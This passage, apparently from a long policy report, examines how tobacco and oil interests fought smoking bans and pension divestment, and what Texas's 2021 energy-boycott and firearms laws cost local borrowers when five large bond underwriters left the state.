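| Studies | 31 | 60 |
| Concluded that bans hurt business | 29 | 0 |
| Had all four features | 0 | 21 |
| Appeared in a peer-reviewed journal | 1 | 23 |

The reviewers could not trace the funding of the remaining six studies, all of which concluded that bans did harm. Of the 21 strongest studies, four found that sales rose and the rest found no loss.

The funding source predicted a study's conclusion better than its methods did. Thirty-nine of the independently funded studies also lacked at least one of the four features, and none of them found harm, so weak methods alone do not explain the split. The reviewers were tobacco control researchers with views of their own, but one of the three people who classified the studies did not know who had funded them, and the three disagreed about the conclusion of only one study.

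The strong studies measured whole sectors, so they do not rule out losses at a particular bar whose regulars came to smoke. The owner of such a bar could oppose a ban in good faith and still be wrong about its effect on the trade as a whole.

### The "Spanish model"

Accommodation had its clearest legislative success in Spain. In 1999 Philip Morris hired a public relations agency to run Traditional Hospitality in Spain and Courtesy of Choice in Latin America. It also commissioned a study that predicted a proposed bill would cut restaurant revenue by 7 percent. A law that took effect in 2006 banned smoking in workplaces but let bars and restaurants smaller than 100 square meters choose whether to allow it. Larger ones could have separate smoking rooms. Schneider and colleagues point out that this put something close to both of the company's formats into national law.

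Schneider and colleagues list nine European countries, including Spain, and five in Latin America that had partial bans with similar exceptions between 2006 and 2011. In Germany, tobacco lobbyists, the liberal party and the hotel and restaurant association all recommended the "Spanish model". The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that a total ban would be lawful, but it also set an interim exception for one-room bars under 75 square meters that served no prepared food and admitted no minors. Most German states then wrote that exception into law. Opponents of the Dutch smoking ban could now cite a "German model", and in 2010 the Netherlands exempted small bars that the owner ran without staff. According to news reports, these made up more than 3,000 of the country's roughly 5,500 bars.

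Philip Morris was not responsible for all of this. Four of the nine European countries had never hosted its program, including Germany, where the company held back to avoid offending the national industry association. An exemption for small bars appeals to legislators for ordinary reasons, and once one respectable country has adopted it, others can copy it without a tobacco company's help.

Bavaria abolished its exceptions by referendum in 2010. Spain abolished its own in January 2011, after accommodation had delayed a comprehensive ban there by five years. The change followed evaluations of the Spanish law and good reports from Ireland and the United Kingdom, which had comprehensive bans.

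### How a weak law can block a strong one

In the United States, smoking bans spread from city to city. By the end of 1995, about 1,006 communities had passed some kind of tobacco ordinance, according to *Preemption in tobacco control* (1997). Tobacco companies had lobbyists in every state capital but could hardly fight ordinances before a thousand local councils, where local doctors and parents often opposed them.

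Preemption moved the fight over smoking rules from city councils to state legislatures. Suppose a state requires every restaurant to have a nonsmoking section. A city may still ban smoking in restaurants altogether, unless the state law also forbids local governments to adopt stricter rules, in which case the city's ban is void. A legislator who votes for such a law can truthfully tell constituents that it restricts smoking, even though many of their own councils would have restricted it more.

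By the time of the 1997 article, the industry had advanced preemptive laws in 29 states, including laws on advertising and sales to minors as well as smoking. It often attached preemption to bills that health groups wanted, and it sometimes proposed removing all local control over tobacco. Companies also sued cities, arguing that state law already overrode local ordinances, but they usually lost, as Nixon, Mahmoud and Glantz report in *Tobacco industry litigation to deter local public health ordinances*.

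Residents learn about second-hand smoke from a council hearing on a smoking ban, and the next town gets an example to follow. *Preemption in Tobacco Control: A Framework for Other Areas of Public Health* finds that preemption discouraged public debate and slowed the spread of policies between communities. Preemption also divided health groups, which had to decide whether a statewide law was worth the loss of local power.

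States were slow to repeal their preemption laws. That study counts 25 state laws preempting local smoking rules, ten of which had been fully repealed, after an average of 11 years. Other counts are lower because they define preemption differently. In the late 1990s, 18 states barred local rules on smoking in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* puts the number at 12 at the end of 2011. At least 11 states still preempted local smoke-free workplace laws in 2021, according to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, so there were probably few repeals in the decade after 2011.

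In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal its preemption of local smoking bans. Eight others followed by the end of 2011, though North Carolina did so only for some settings. Some legislatures dropped preemption when they passed a statewide smoking ban, and others repealed it separately. In Kentucky and South Carolina, courts ruled that laws widely thought to be preemptive did not stop cities from passing their own bans.

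Louisiana shows how many local laws could follow the repeal of a state override. In 2006, the state's health groups accepted a state law that exempted bars and casinos, partly because it restored cities' right to pass stricter laws. Between 2011 and 2021 they won 30 local laws, according to *Securing Smokefree Laws Covering Casinos and Bars in Louisiana* (Wakefield and Glantz, 2022).

### Proposition 188

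California's legislators, and then its voters, considered almost the same preemptive measure. In June 1993 the state Assembly voted 42 to 34 for Assembly Bill 996, which would have replaced local smoking rules with a weak state standard. After a Senate committee killed the bill that August, Philip Morris turned to a ballot initiative, Proposition 188, which would have overturned about 300 local laws and a new state law that made most indoor workplaces smoke-free. The initiative would also have been hard to undo, because amending it would have taken a two-thirds vote of the legislature, as the Los Angeles Times' editorial *Prop. 188* warned.

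The campaign presented the initiative as an anti-smoking measure. *Undermining Popular Government* (Aguinaga, Macdonald and colleagues, 1995) reports that a committee named Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions collected the signatures. The secretary of state criticized its petition drive for possibly misrepresenting what the initiative would do. The committee then relied on direct mail that called the proposed rules "tough but fair", and its representatives avoided most public debates. A voter who disliked smoke could easily have supported the initiative by mistake, and it led in early polls.

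The proposition's opponents had little money, so they focused on telling voters who was paying for it. In September 1994 a foundation paid for advertisements that listed the five largest contributors on each side. Those on the yes side were all tobacco companies, while those on the no side were the American Cancer Society, the lung and heart associations, a health insurer and the state's doctors. The yes campaign had to respond with television and radio commercials, which at first named only its committee as sponsor. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, an advocacy group, complained to the Federal Communications Commission and forced the campaign to add that the committee represented hotels, restaurants, "Philip Morris, Inc., and other tobacco companies".

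Tobacco companies spent $18.9 million, about 14 times the $1.3 million that the health coalition raised. In November voters rejected the proposition by 70.7 percent to 29.3 percent, and it lost in every county. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Industry Power May Go Up in Smoke, Foes Say* attributed the collapse in support to voters learning who had funded the measure. The timing is consistent with that explanation, though voters were also learning what the measure would do. Macdonald, Aguinaga and Glantz (1997), in *The defeat of Philip Morris' 'California uniform tobacco control Act'*, judge that the companies nearly succeeded. That judgment can only apply to the early months of the campaign, since the proposition lost by 41 points.

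The Assembly passed the bill knowing that the tobacco industry was behind it. Aguinaga and colleagues found that 41 members had supported the bill although their districts later rejected the proposition. Those members had received an average of $29,588 from the industry, compared with $6,609 for members whose votes matched their districts'. The companies may have given to legislators who already agreed with them, so the difference does not prove that the money changed votes. Still, the industry could win in the Assembly with a proposal that two-thirds of voters would reject.

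The state workplace law that survived also preempted local smoking rules. Its supporters argued that cities did not need the power to pass their own rules if workplaces were going to be entirely smoke-free. But the law had exceptions, including one that let hotels allow smoking in up to 65 percent of guest rooms. In Santa Monica, a new city council dropped a recently passed local ordinance in favor of the state's rules.

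### Why accommodation gave way

The compromise accommodated smoking and nonsmoking customers but not employees. Diners could choose another table, but waiters had to work in the smoking section, and no seating plan or affordable ventilation system solved that problem. Once the debate turned to workers' health, owners also had to consider their own liability, as the California Restaurant Association had done.

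Philip Morris had hoped that ventilation companies would take over the campaign to make a profit, but in 1999 it was still complaining that they did not see accommodation as a business opportunity. Hotels restricted smoking faster than the law required. When Zakarian and colleagues surveyed California hotels in 2009 and 2010, smoking was allowed in only 7 percent of rooms, and 61 percent of the hotels had no smoking rooms.

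The alliance weakened in Europe too. Between 2007 and 2009 the European Union prepared a recommendation that member states adopt comprehensive smoking bans. Weishaar, Amos and Collin (2015), in *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy*, found that other trade groups often turned down tobacco companies' approaches because of a "fear of association". The stigma that accommodation was supposed to prevent had reached the industry's allies. HOTREC, which had once wanted the money under another name, offered little opposition. The tobacco companies were also divided. Most wanted exemptions for bars and restaurants, but Philip Morris International backed a ban in general indoor public spaces and used the debate to promote smokeless tobacco. The recommendation was not binding, so the industry had less reason to fight it than it would a law.

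Casinos kept using the program's arguments after it ended. When New Orleans considered banning smoking in bars and casinos in 2014, the casino operator Harrah's and its allies predicted lost revenue and jobs, and Harrah's later offered to create smoking sections. The American Public Health Association, whose annual meeting had brought about 12,000 people to the city, said it would not return without a ban. The city council passed one unanimously in January 2015. In Baton Rouge, casinos argued that ventilation made a ban unnecessary, and the proposal failed in 2016 when the council split six to six. Health groups won on their second attempt.

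## How tobacco and oil interests argued against divestment by public funds

In the 1990s, health campaigners asked state pension funds to sell their tobacco shares. *Keeping Public Institutions Invested in Tobacco* (Wander and Malone, 2007) describes three questions the campaigners raised. They asked whether it was ethical to fund public spending with profits from a product that causes addiction and disease, whether it was good social policy given what smoking cost in health care and lost productivity, and whether it was wise to own shares in an industry facing more and more lawsuits. Philip Morris, which led the opposition, tried to limit the discussion to the third question because tobacco shares had usually paid well.

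### How Philip Morris reached the trustees

Wander and Malone searched the tobacco companies' published internal files and found more than 1,100 documents relevant to divestment. Their paper, *Minding the stock* (2003), reports that divestment campaigners held press conferences and used legislative hearings, while senior executives worked privately. The executives used overlapping board memberships, old school ties and professional societies to reach the decision-makers, directly or through well-chosen intermediaries.

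The industry also gathered intelligence on the divestment movement, according to SourceWatch's *Divestment of tobacco industry funds*. Seven states sold tobacco shares between 1996 and 2000, and attempts in at least 18 others failed. The industry was not responsible for all of those failures, since pension boards have their own reasons to resist being told what to sell.

Philip Morris set out its case against divestment in a six-page paper in February 2000. Parke reported in *Divestment report being questioned* (2001) that officers of the pension fund in Alameda County, California, included the paper in the background material for their board, which was considering divestment.

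The paper relied partly on a study by Wilshire Associates, a firm that advises pension funds. In 1996, Washington State's investment board had hired Wilshire to compare keeping tobacco shares with selling them. Wilshire stressed to the board that index funds with and without tobacco showed no "statistically significant" difference in returns, meaning that chance could explain the gap. Philip Morris hired the firm shortly afterwards. According to *Over the line?* (Wander and Malone, 2005), Wilshire emphasized the same insignificant differences in its report for the company. It added that Philip Morris shares had beaten the index funds, and that both had far outperformed a haphazard sample of socially responsible funds.

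The numbers in the two reports could both have been accurate. Funds that held tobacco had earned more, but the difference was small enough that it could have been luck. Wilshire stressed the higher returns to one client and the possibility of luck to the other.

Philip Morris distributed the report both directly and through Richard Koppes, a respected pension fund expert who appears to have disguised his connection with the company. The 2000 paper did disclose in a footnote that Philip Morris had funded the study. When the University of California later considered excluding tobacco, Wilshire was its consultant too. A senior vice president told Parke that the earlier work did not affect the firm's role.

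### What fiduciary duty requires

Pension trustees are fiduciaries, meaning they manage money for other people and must put those people's interests first. Their two main duties are loyalty, which means acting for the fund's members, and prudence, which means investing with the care and skill of a sensible person doing the same job. California's constitution requires trustees to act "solely in the interest of" members and their beneficiaries. They must also spread the fund's investments to limit losses and maximize returns, unless doing so is clearly imprudent. A 1974 federal law imposes a similar duty on private pension funds, and many public funds follow its main rules even though they don't have to, as The Motley Fool explained in 1997.

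A trustee's duty to pensioners limits the reasons for selling shares more than it limits which shares can be sold. A trustee who sells tobacco shares because cigarettes kill has arguably put a public cause ahead of the pensioners, but one who sells them for fear that lawsuits will bankrupt the companies has fulfilled the duty. Philip Morris and divestment campaigners could therefore both cite the duty to trustees, the company arguing that it forbade divestment and the campaigners that it required it.

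### Washington State and Massachusetts

In 1997 a committee of Washington State's investment board voted unanimously to recommend selling its tobacco shares. The governor told The Spokesman-Review that with so many lawsuits pending, "holding tobacco stocks would not be a good investment". The head of the state's lung association welcomed the vote as an acknowledgment that Washington should not profit at the expense of public health.

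The full board, which could consider only economics, took up the proposal in July. It fell one vote short of the five it needed. Tobacco made up less than 1 percent of the state's $32 billion in investments. The Spokesman-Review reported that the member who proposed the sale said it would have passed if the representative of police and firefighters had not missed the meeting, but he did not plan to seek the fifth vote. The absence may have helped prevent the sale as much as any argument did. Still, treating the sale as a financial question helped Philip Morris even where the numbers favored neither side, because a board that sees no significant difference between selling and keeping shares has no strong reason to act.

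In Massachusetts, the state treasurer said he could not support divestment unless the law changed, according to The Motley Fool. The legislature then changed it with *An Act Requiring Divestment of Tobacco Stocks, Securities or Other Obligations*, which barred public pension funds from making new investments in any company that gets more than 15 percent of its revenue from tobacco. One co-sponsor, Warren Tolman, saw the bill as a way to stigmatize the companies, according to Trillium's *Fossil Fuel Divestment Weighed by Massachusetts Legislature*. Legislators could act openly on that motive because they were not trustees. The state's pension regulator, PERAC, still enforces the ban and in April 2026 issued a list of the companies it covers.

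Fiduciary duty stopped protecting tobacco shares once legislators rewrote it, but they could also rewrite it in the industry's favor. SourceWatch reports that the industry promoted laws against considering social concerns when managing government funds, and that some states passed laws that made it difficult to exclude tobacco. Later model bills on pension fiduciaries used the same idea.

### What leaving tobacco cost CalPERS

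The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the United States, has kept the most detailed account of what divestment cost. In 1998 it opposed a bill on tobacco divestment. One official agreed with the bill on its merits but feared it would set a precedent for legislators to meddle in investment decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CalPERS Opposes Tobacco Divestment*. Two years later the fund decided on its own to sell its tobacco shares. Tobacco share prices had fallen by more than 45 percent in two years, and many people expected lawsuits to ruin the industry.

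In CalPERS's *Review of Tobacco Restrictions* (2016), the fund's staff reported that tobacco shares worldwide had returned about 915 percent from the end of 2002 to June 2016, compared with 162 percent for the market as a whole. Wilshire Associates, by then a consultant to the CalPERS board, estimated that the exclusion had cost the fund $3.68 billion. The firm estimated the missed returns and transaction costs, then compounded each year's gain or loss at the whole fund's rate of return. Early losses therefore kept growing, as the money would have if CalPERS had earned and reinvested it.

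The total was about 1.2 percent of a $295 billion fund after roughly 15 years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. That is still a lot of money for a fund whose assets covered less than 70 percent of what it owed. *CalPERS’ Fiduciary Counsel Robert Klausner, Calls CalPERS’ Divestiture of Tobacco Stocks* (2016), a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, called Wilshire's analysis "troublingly thin on methodology" and suggested that one key assumption had inflated the cost.

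Klausner, the fund's fiduciary lawyer, considered the divestment a breach of duty. That is hard to accept for the original sale, because the constitution judges trustees by "the circumstances then prevailing", and in 2000 the danger looked real. The objection is stronger against keeping the exclusion for years after the danger had receded. The staff similarly argued that a good investment manager reconsiders a decision as prices change, whereas a divestment policy stays fixed. They recommended lifting the restrictions, adding that they saw no effect on the industry's access to capital and no convincing evidence of an effect on smoking.

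Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher, replied that CalPERS also pays state retirees' medical bills, which smoking raises (UCSF, 2016). On this view, the fund's members lose from smoking even when tobacco shares do well. CalPERS staff answered that running health insurance was a separate job from managing pension money. A Wilshire director told the New York Sun, in *Big Funds Eye Reinvesting in Tobacco Firms*, that funds that reasoned as Glantz did "would have to divest in McDonald's, or Anheuser-Busch" too.

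Wilshire gave a technical version of the warning that other industries would be next. In 2001 it told the University of California that excluding tobacco alone would have a "very marginal" effect on its portfolio, but that a "slippery slope" of further exclusions could make its index funds hard to manage. The worry had some basis, since by 2015 CalPERS had also excluded investments connected with Iran, Sudan and certain firearms, though tobacco had cost it far more, according to Fortune (2016). But Wilshire estimated that screening out some companies in emerging markets had earned CalPERS an extra $592 million by June 2018, according to Chief Investment Officer's *CalPERS Decision to Divest from Tobacco Is Costly* (2018).

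CalPERS received 156 comments from members who opposed reinvesting in tobacco or supported the existing policy, and two emails in favor of reinvesting. SEIU Local 1000, a union of state employees, also sided with the campaigners. In December 2016 the investment committee voted 9 to 3 to reject its staff's advice to reinvest. The free-market R Street Institute's *CalPERS considers* notes that committee members still defended the exclusion as a financial decision. The committee also extended the exclusion to about $550 million of tobacco holdings run by outside managers, according to Truth Initiative's *California state pension fund extends tobacco divestment*.

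Jason Perez, a CalPERS committee member, tried to reverse the tobacco exclusion in March 2019 and again later, when only one colleague voted with him. By then Wilshire estimated that the fund had forgone $3.6 billion in gains from January 2001 to June 2020, according to Chief Investment Officer's *CalPERS Rejects Reinvesting in Tobacco Again*. That was slightly less than the 2016 estimate, and the fund had recently done better without tobacco, so the cost of an exclusion evidently depends a good deal on when it is measured.

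### The oil industry's studies

Opponents of fossil fuel divestment made the same appeal to duty. *Imagining sustainable energy and mobility transitions* quotes one as saying "we have a fiduciary duty to make a maximum return on our investment". The Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA), which represents oil and gas producers, backed this argument with estimates. In 2015 it paid Daniel Fischel, a University of Chicago law professor and chairman of the consultancy Compass Lexecon, to estimate what divestment would cost university endowments.

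Fischel's *Fossil Fuel Divestment* started from diversification, which means holding assets that rise and fall at different times to keep the whole portfolio steadier. Fischel sorted American shares into ten sectors and tracked them from 1965 to 2014. Energy shares moved least in step with the rest of the market, so in principle an investor would lose more diversification by dropping them than by dropping any other sector.

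Fischel then looked for the mix of energy and other shares that had produced the best return for its risk over those 50 years. This mix returned 6.5 percentage points a year more than a nearly riskless investment, while a portfolio without energy shares returned 5.8 points more. The mix was also slightly more volatile, so he moved part of it into short-term government debt until the two portfolios were equally volatile, which reduced its advantage to about 0.5 percentage points a year. Over the full period, $100 would have grown to about $14,600 with energy shares and $11,200 without them, or 23 percent less.

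The comparison was biased because it could only find that divestment had a cost of zero or more. Fischel chose the best mix by looking back over the same 50 years on which he then tested it. One of the possible mixes held no energy shares, so the best mix could not do worse than the divested portfolio. No endowment in 1965 could have known the best proportions. Fischel acknowledged a claim that endowments would have done better over the previous decade without fossil fuel companies, but replied that such short periods can mislead. That is a fair point, though a long average is also weak evidence that oil will do as well in the next 50 years.

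Fischel also argued that divestment would not hurt the oil companies. If a sale pushed a share below its real value, other investors would buy it for the profit and restore the price. University endowments held about $23 billion in energy and natural resources, less than 1 percent of the market value of the 200 companies on one campaign's list. He cited a study of 21 dates on which pension funds announced divestment from companies operating in South Africa under apartheid. The companies' share prices did not react significantly on 16 of the dates, fell on three and rose on two.

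If that is right, divestment posed little threat to the share prices of the IPAA's members, and the IPAA was probably more concerned about their reputation. Tobacco companies had worried that divestment by medical schools would amount to a censure of the industry.

Fischel disclosed his funding in the report's first footnote. DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Industry Funds Study* (2015), from a website critical of the industry, complained that readers of his *Wall Street Journal* article about the report learned of it only at the end. Funding does not make a calculation wrong, but the IPAA went on to commission several more studies, and their headline figures all pointed the same way:

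- Bradford Cornell, a finance professor who was also a consultant at Compass Lexecon, estimated in 2015 that five leading universities could together lose more than $195 million a year (PR Newswire's *New Report*).
- Hendrik Bessembinder estimated that transaction and compliance costs alone would take 2 to 12 percent of an endowment's value over 20 years (IPAA's *Forget Lost Returns*).
- Fischel and two colleagues estimated that 11 large public pension funds could lose up to $4.9 trillion over the long term (IPAA's *Divestment of Pensions Could Cost Trillions* (2017)).

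Bessembinder's range is wide because nobody agrees on what a fund must sell. Fischel compared two campaign lists, of 192 and 88 companies, and found only 11 companies on both. A simple rule costs much less to follow. CalPERS spent about $1.4 million in transaction costs to sell its tobacco shares, although tobacco is a smaller and more clearly defined industry than fossil fuels.

The IPAA presented such work to decision makers through a project called Divestment Facts. It sent the New York State Senate a study by Fischel, Fiore and Kendall, *Cost of Fossil Fuel Divestment for Public Pension Funds*, which covered funds in New York and Colorado.

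### Persuading investors and punishing them

Philip Morris and the IPAA mostly tried to persuade investors that divesting would cost them money. Investors who found the argument weak, or thought divesting was worth the cost, could still do it. By August 2024, 210 banks, insurers, pension funds and other institutions had signed a pledge to withhold investment and financial services from the tobacco industry, according to *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments*.

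Energy-boycott laws go beyond argument by punishing financial firms that officials judge to be boycotting energy companies. A bank that dismisses Fischel's estimates can still lose a state's business. The tobacco industry had sometimes gone beyond argument too, implicitly threatening to withhold grants from medical schools that were considering divestment. But a company can withhold only its own money, and six of 12 leading medical schools sold their tobacco shares anyway.

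## The Texas energy-boycott law and what it cost local borrowers

Texas was the first state to punish financial firms for shunning fossil fuels. Its energy-boycott law, Senate Bill 13, passed 28 to 3 in the state Senate and 121 to 26 in the House, and took effect on September 1, 2021.

The law requires state funds to sell their shares in banks on the state's boycott list, but these sales do a bank little harm. A bank that refuses to sign the no-boycott pledge loses significant business because it can't take larger public contracts. This may also cost the governments that used the bank, which in Texas included cities, counties and school districts that needed to borrow.

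### How a firm got on the list

Under the law Texas enacted, a company boycotts energy companies if, "without an ordinary business purpose", it refuses to deal with them or takes other action intended to penalize them or limit business with them. An earlier draft covered only actions "solely or primarily" intended to do this. A bank may still turn down a driller because it expects the loan to go bad, but not because the driller works in fossil fuels and hasn't pledged to exceed legal environmental standards. Nor may it shun another firm for doing business with such a driller.

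The law then set out a procedure, here as enacted, before a 2026 court ruling on it:

1. The comptroller gathered evidence from public sources, including nonprofits and research firms, and could ask a firm to state in writing that it did not boycott energy companies. The law presumed that a firm that did not answer within 60 days was boycotting them.
2. The comptroller published a list of the boycotting firms and updated it at least once a year. Only publicly traded financial companies could be on it.
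3. Five state pension systems and the permanent school fund, an endowment for public schools, had 30 days to report what they held in the listed firms.
4. Each fund wrote to the firms whose shares it held, warning them and offering them a chance to explain. A firm that stopped boycotting within 90 days came off the list.
5. If the firm did not stop, the fund had to sell at least half its shares within 180 days of the notice and the rest within 360 days.

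The comptroller could accept a firm's written answer without investigating further, so a firm might avoid the list by signing a denial. A firm that objected to being listed had little recourse, because the law barred private lawsuits over any decision made under the investment rules and made anyone who sued anyway pay the other side's legal costs.

The law gave the funds several exemptions. They did not have to sell holdings in investment funds run by outside managers, though they had to ask those managers to drop the listed firms or offer a similar fund without them. They could stop selling if "clear and convincing evidence" showed that the sales would lose them money or make a portfolio stray from its benchmark index. They could also ignore any requirement they judged inconsistent with their fiduciary duty, the same duty the tobacco and oil industries had cited against divestment.

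### The pledge in public contracts

The contract rule covered far more companies than the list did. It applied to almost any for-profit company with ten or more full-time employees that signed a contract worth at least $100,000 in public money, whether with the state or a school district. These companies, including banks that had never been on the comptroller's list, had to declare in the contract that they did not boycott energy companies and would not do so while the contract lasted.

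A government could skip the pledge if it determined that the requirement conflicted with its legal duties in issuing debt or managing money. A city that interpreted this exemption broadly might have been able to use any bank for its bond sales. Several large banks left the market anyway, so the exemption evidently did little to reassure them.

A second law, Senate Bill 19, took effect on the same day and barred public contracts with companies that discriminated against the firearms industry. Texas Public Radio (2022) reported that a House committee heard such a proposal minutes after the energy bill. Its sponsor said the National Rifle Association and the firearms industry's trade association supported it. The contract threshold was again $100,000.

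The firearms law was harder for some banks to satisfy. A bank accused of boycotting oil could argue about its purpose, but a published rule about guns was much harder to explain away. After mass shootings in Las Vegas in 2017 and at a Florida high school in 2018, Citigroup adopted a policy of limiting credit for retailers that sold guns without completed background checks, sold them to people under 21, or sold high-capacity magazines or bump stocks (devices that make a rifle fire faster). JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs introduced similar policies.

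### How a city sells a bond

A city that wants to build a water system borrows by selling bonds. It usually sells the whole issue to a bank, called an underwriter, which resells the bonds to investors. The city can choose the underwriter by auction or by negotiation.

Before an auction, the city and its advisers decide how much to borrow and when to repay it. Underwriters then submit sealed bids stating the yield, or annual return, at which they would buy the bonds. The lowest yield wins because it costs the city least. Richmond, Texas, received five bids at one such auction, and Baker Group won with a yield of 2.3854 percent.

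Yields rise when fewer banks bid because each has less reason to offer its best price. Suppose a bank could profitably take an issue at 2.40 percent and expects its strongest rival to offer 2.60 percent. It may bid 2.55 percent and keep the difference. If seven banks are bidding, a rival may well offer 2.45 percent, so the first bank has to bid closer to 2.40 percent. The yield also rises if the bank that would have made the best offer is among those that left.

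In a negotiated sale, the city picks an underwriter early and works out the terms with it. The underwriter can gauge investors' interest before setting a price, which helps when the market is uncertain, but it faces no rival bids on the final terms. Studies disagree about whether negotiated sales cost cities more or less than auctions.

A large national bank also has bond buyers across the country. This matters in Texas because investors elsewhere hold many of the local bonds. The state has no income tax, so its residents get no state tax break for buying them.

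### The five banks that left

*Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) contains the most careful estimate of what the two laws cost. Daniel Garrett was at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and Ivan Ivanov was at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They identified five underwriters that stopped working in Texas in September 2021 but continued in other states: JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity Capital Markets.

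Texas lost five of its 62 active underwriters. Those five had underwritten about 35 percent of the state's municipal debt and made just over a quarter of the bids by value. Their average Texas issue was $135 million, compared with $21 million for the other underwriters.

The firearms law, Senate Bill 19, probably caused most of these exits. Garrett and Ivanov say that the laws, "particularly" Senate Bill 19, seemed to target the four large banks, all of which had firearms policies. They attribute Fidelity's exit to both laws. The comptroller's first list under the energy law, Senate Bill 13, appeared in August 2022, almost a year after the banks left, and included none of the five. The energy pledge applied from the first day, so it may have contributed. Because the laws took effect together, the study cannot separate the cost of one from the cost of the other, and it is wrong to attribute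 all of it to Senate Bill 13.

The energy law was more clearly responsible for the later exclusion of UBS. The bank was on the comptroller's list, according to The Bond Buyer's *Underwriter bans mean Texas taxpayers pay more for bonds, new study says*. By March 2024 the attorney general's office had also ousted Barclays and Citigroup, which had earlier tried to return.

### Comparing borrowers

Interest rates change for many reasons, so comparing Texas bonds before and after September 2021 would reveal little about the law's effect. Garrett and Ivanov relied on governments' tendency to rehire the same underwriters. They calculated what share of each borrower's bonds, by value, the five banks had underwritten between 2007 and 2016. The school district in Mesquite, near Dallas, had never used these banks, while the one in Pflugerville, near Austin, had sold about 70 percent of its bonds through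 them.

If the exits raised costs, yields should have risen more for governments like Pflugerville's than for those like Mesquite's. In simplified form, the study estimated:

yield = λ × (reliance × after the laws) + borrower effect + date effect + maturity effect

"After the laws" is 1 for bonds sold from September 2021 onward and 0 for earlier ones. The borrower effect accounts for lasting differences between governments, the date effect for changes in the whole market, and the maturity effect for the length of the bond. After these adjustments, λ is the extra yield associated with having relied on the departed banks.

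A second version also compared reliant Texas borrowers with reliant borrowers in other states, in case something other than the law had affected the big banks' usual customers. A third gave more weight to borrowers that were similar in features such as the size and number of their bond issues.

The table gives the results in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point.

| Comparison | Earlier reliance on the five banks | Extra yield |
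|---|---|---|
| Within Texas | At least 10 percent | 17 |
| Within Texas | At least 20 percent | 20 |
| Within Texas | More than half | 38 |
| Within Texas, weighted for similarity | More than half | 27 |
| Texas and other states | More than half | 30 or 41, depending on the controls |

The auctions changed as the theory predicts. Borrowers that relied on the departed banks by 9 percentage points more than others received about 0.8 fewer bids, and their winning yields rose 3.6 basis points more. Reliant borrowers also turned to negotiation more often, but that result is less secure. It disappeared within Texas when the researchers let the effect of an issue's size change from month to month, whereas the increase in yields remained in the same test.

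Garrett and Ivanov also repeated the analysis as if the laws had taken effect in September 2018, 2019 or 2020, and found no such rise in yields. They calculate that the switch to negotiation and the different mix of underwriters explain at most 17 percent of the increase. Weaker competition plausibly explains most of the rest, though the remaining banks may also have had more work than they could easily handle.

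### What the estimate means for one bond

The most quoted figure, an increase of 0.41 percentage points, is the highest in the table and applies only to Texas governments that had sold more than half their bonds through the five banks. Quartz reported it as the average for municipalities that had relied on the departed underwriters, which makes the increase look more widespread than it was. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.74 points.

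Suppose a school district in this group borrows $50 million for ten years and repays the principal at the end. At 2 percent, about the average Texas yield at the time, it would pay $1 million a year in interest. An extra 0.41 percentage points would add $205,000 a year, or $2.05 million over ten years. The lower estimate of 0.30 points would add $1.5 million over the same period. The study assumes that the five banks' departure did not affect borrowers that had never used them, so a district in that position would pay nothing extra.

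Garrett and Ivanov based their estimate of the statewide cost on the extra yield for an average dollar of borrowing. Texas governments had relied on the five banks for about 32 percent of their borrowing, weighted by issue size. In the study's preferred model, that level of reliance corresponds to an extra yield of 14.4 basis points, or 0.144 percentage points. Texas governments borrowed $31.8 billion from September 2021 through April 2022, so the extra interest came to about $46 million a year. The total is $504 million if the bonds remain outstanding until they mature, with an average duration of 11 years, or $284 million if governments repay them at the first opportunity, with an average duration of 6.2 years.

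The $300 million to $500 million is the extra interest over the life of the bonds Texas sold in those eight months, not the amount it paid during them. An earlier version of the study, reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here’s What It Cost*, estimated $303 million to $532 million. The range fell slightly when the researchers used updated bond data.

The total also depends on the choice of model. In the preferred model, which has more controls, the extra yield is 10.7 basis points for each standard deviation of reliance. In a simpler model it is 6.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero and would give a total of roughly $170 million to $310 million by the same calculation. The findings for the most reliant borrowers are firmer because they are statistically significant in both models.

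The laws appear to have cost borrowers more than they cost the banks. Garrett and Ivanov estimate that the five banks gave up between $54 million in revenue and $95 million in total profit over the same eight months. Even using the lowest published estimate of borrowers' losses and the highest of the banks', Texas governments lost about three times as much as the banks.

### Whether the higher cost lasted

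In April 2022 Citigroup underwrote a $1.2 billion bond issue for Dallas/Fort Worth International Airport. In May JPMorgan told the state in a letter that it complied with the laws and that its lending decisions rested on "ordinary business reasons", a phrase very close to the energy law's wording. Bidding by the five banks then recovered, though not to its old average. The state also began questioning other underwriters, some of which seemed to leave the market for weeks at a time.

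Garrett and Ivanov ended their data in April 2022 because a borrower's history with the five banks no longer showed whether it had lost its underwriter after that. In Brookings' *Gas, guns, and governments*, a summary of the study, they say they could not establish whether the state or the banks had changed their behavior. Their paper also projects a cost of $416 million a year, assuming that the same extra yield eventually applies to all $289 billion of state and local debt in Texas, that no new competitors enter, and that enforcement does not soften.

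Justin Marlowe, who directs the Center for Municipal Finance at the University of Chicago, accepted that the laws had raised costs but said it was unclear whether the effect had lasted, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Texas and Oklahoma Anti-ESG Laws Defended Amid Attacks* (2024). In ImpactAlpha's *Red state bans on ESG-aligned underwriters raise costs for muni issuers*, he said that the cost to each municipality was usually low, partly because Texas has strong regional banks, and that this helped explain why such laws remained politically popular. The researchers told ImpactAlpha that they planned an update.

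Very large borrowers may face greater risks. When Houston was considering a $2.55 billion airport terminal renovation in 2023, its controller, Chris Brown, worried that further bans would leave too few banks with the capital to handle such a deal or the contacts to sell bonds overseas. The finance director also expected the city to pay more for the bank credit that backs its short-term borrowing. These were forecasts, but they concern services that a study of bond yields would not measure.

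### The business group's $700 million

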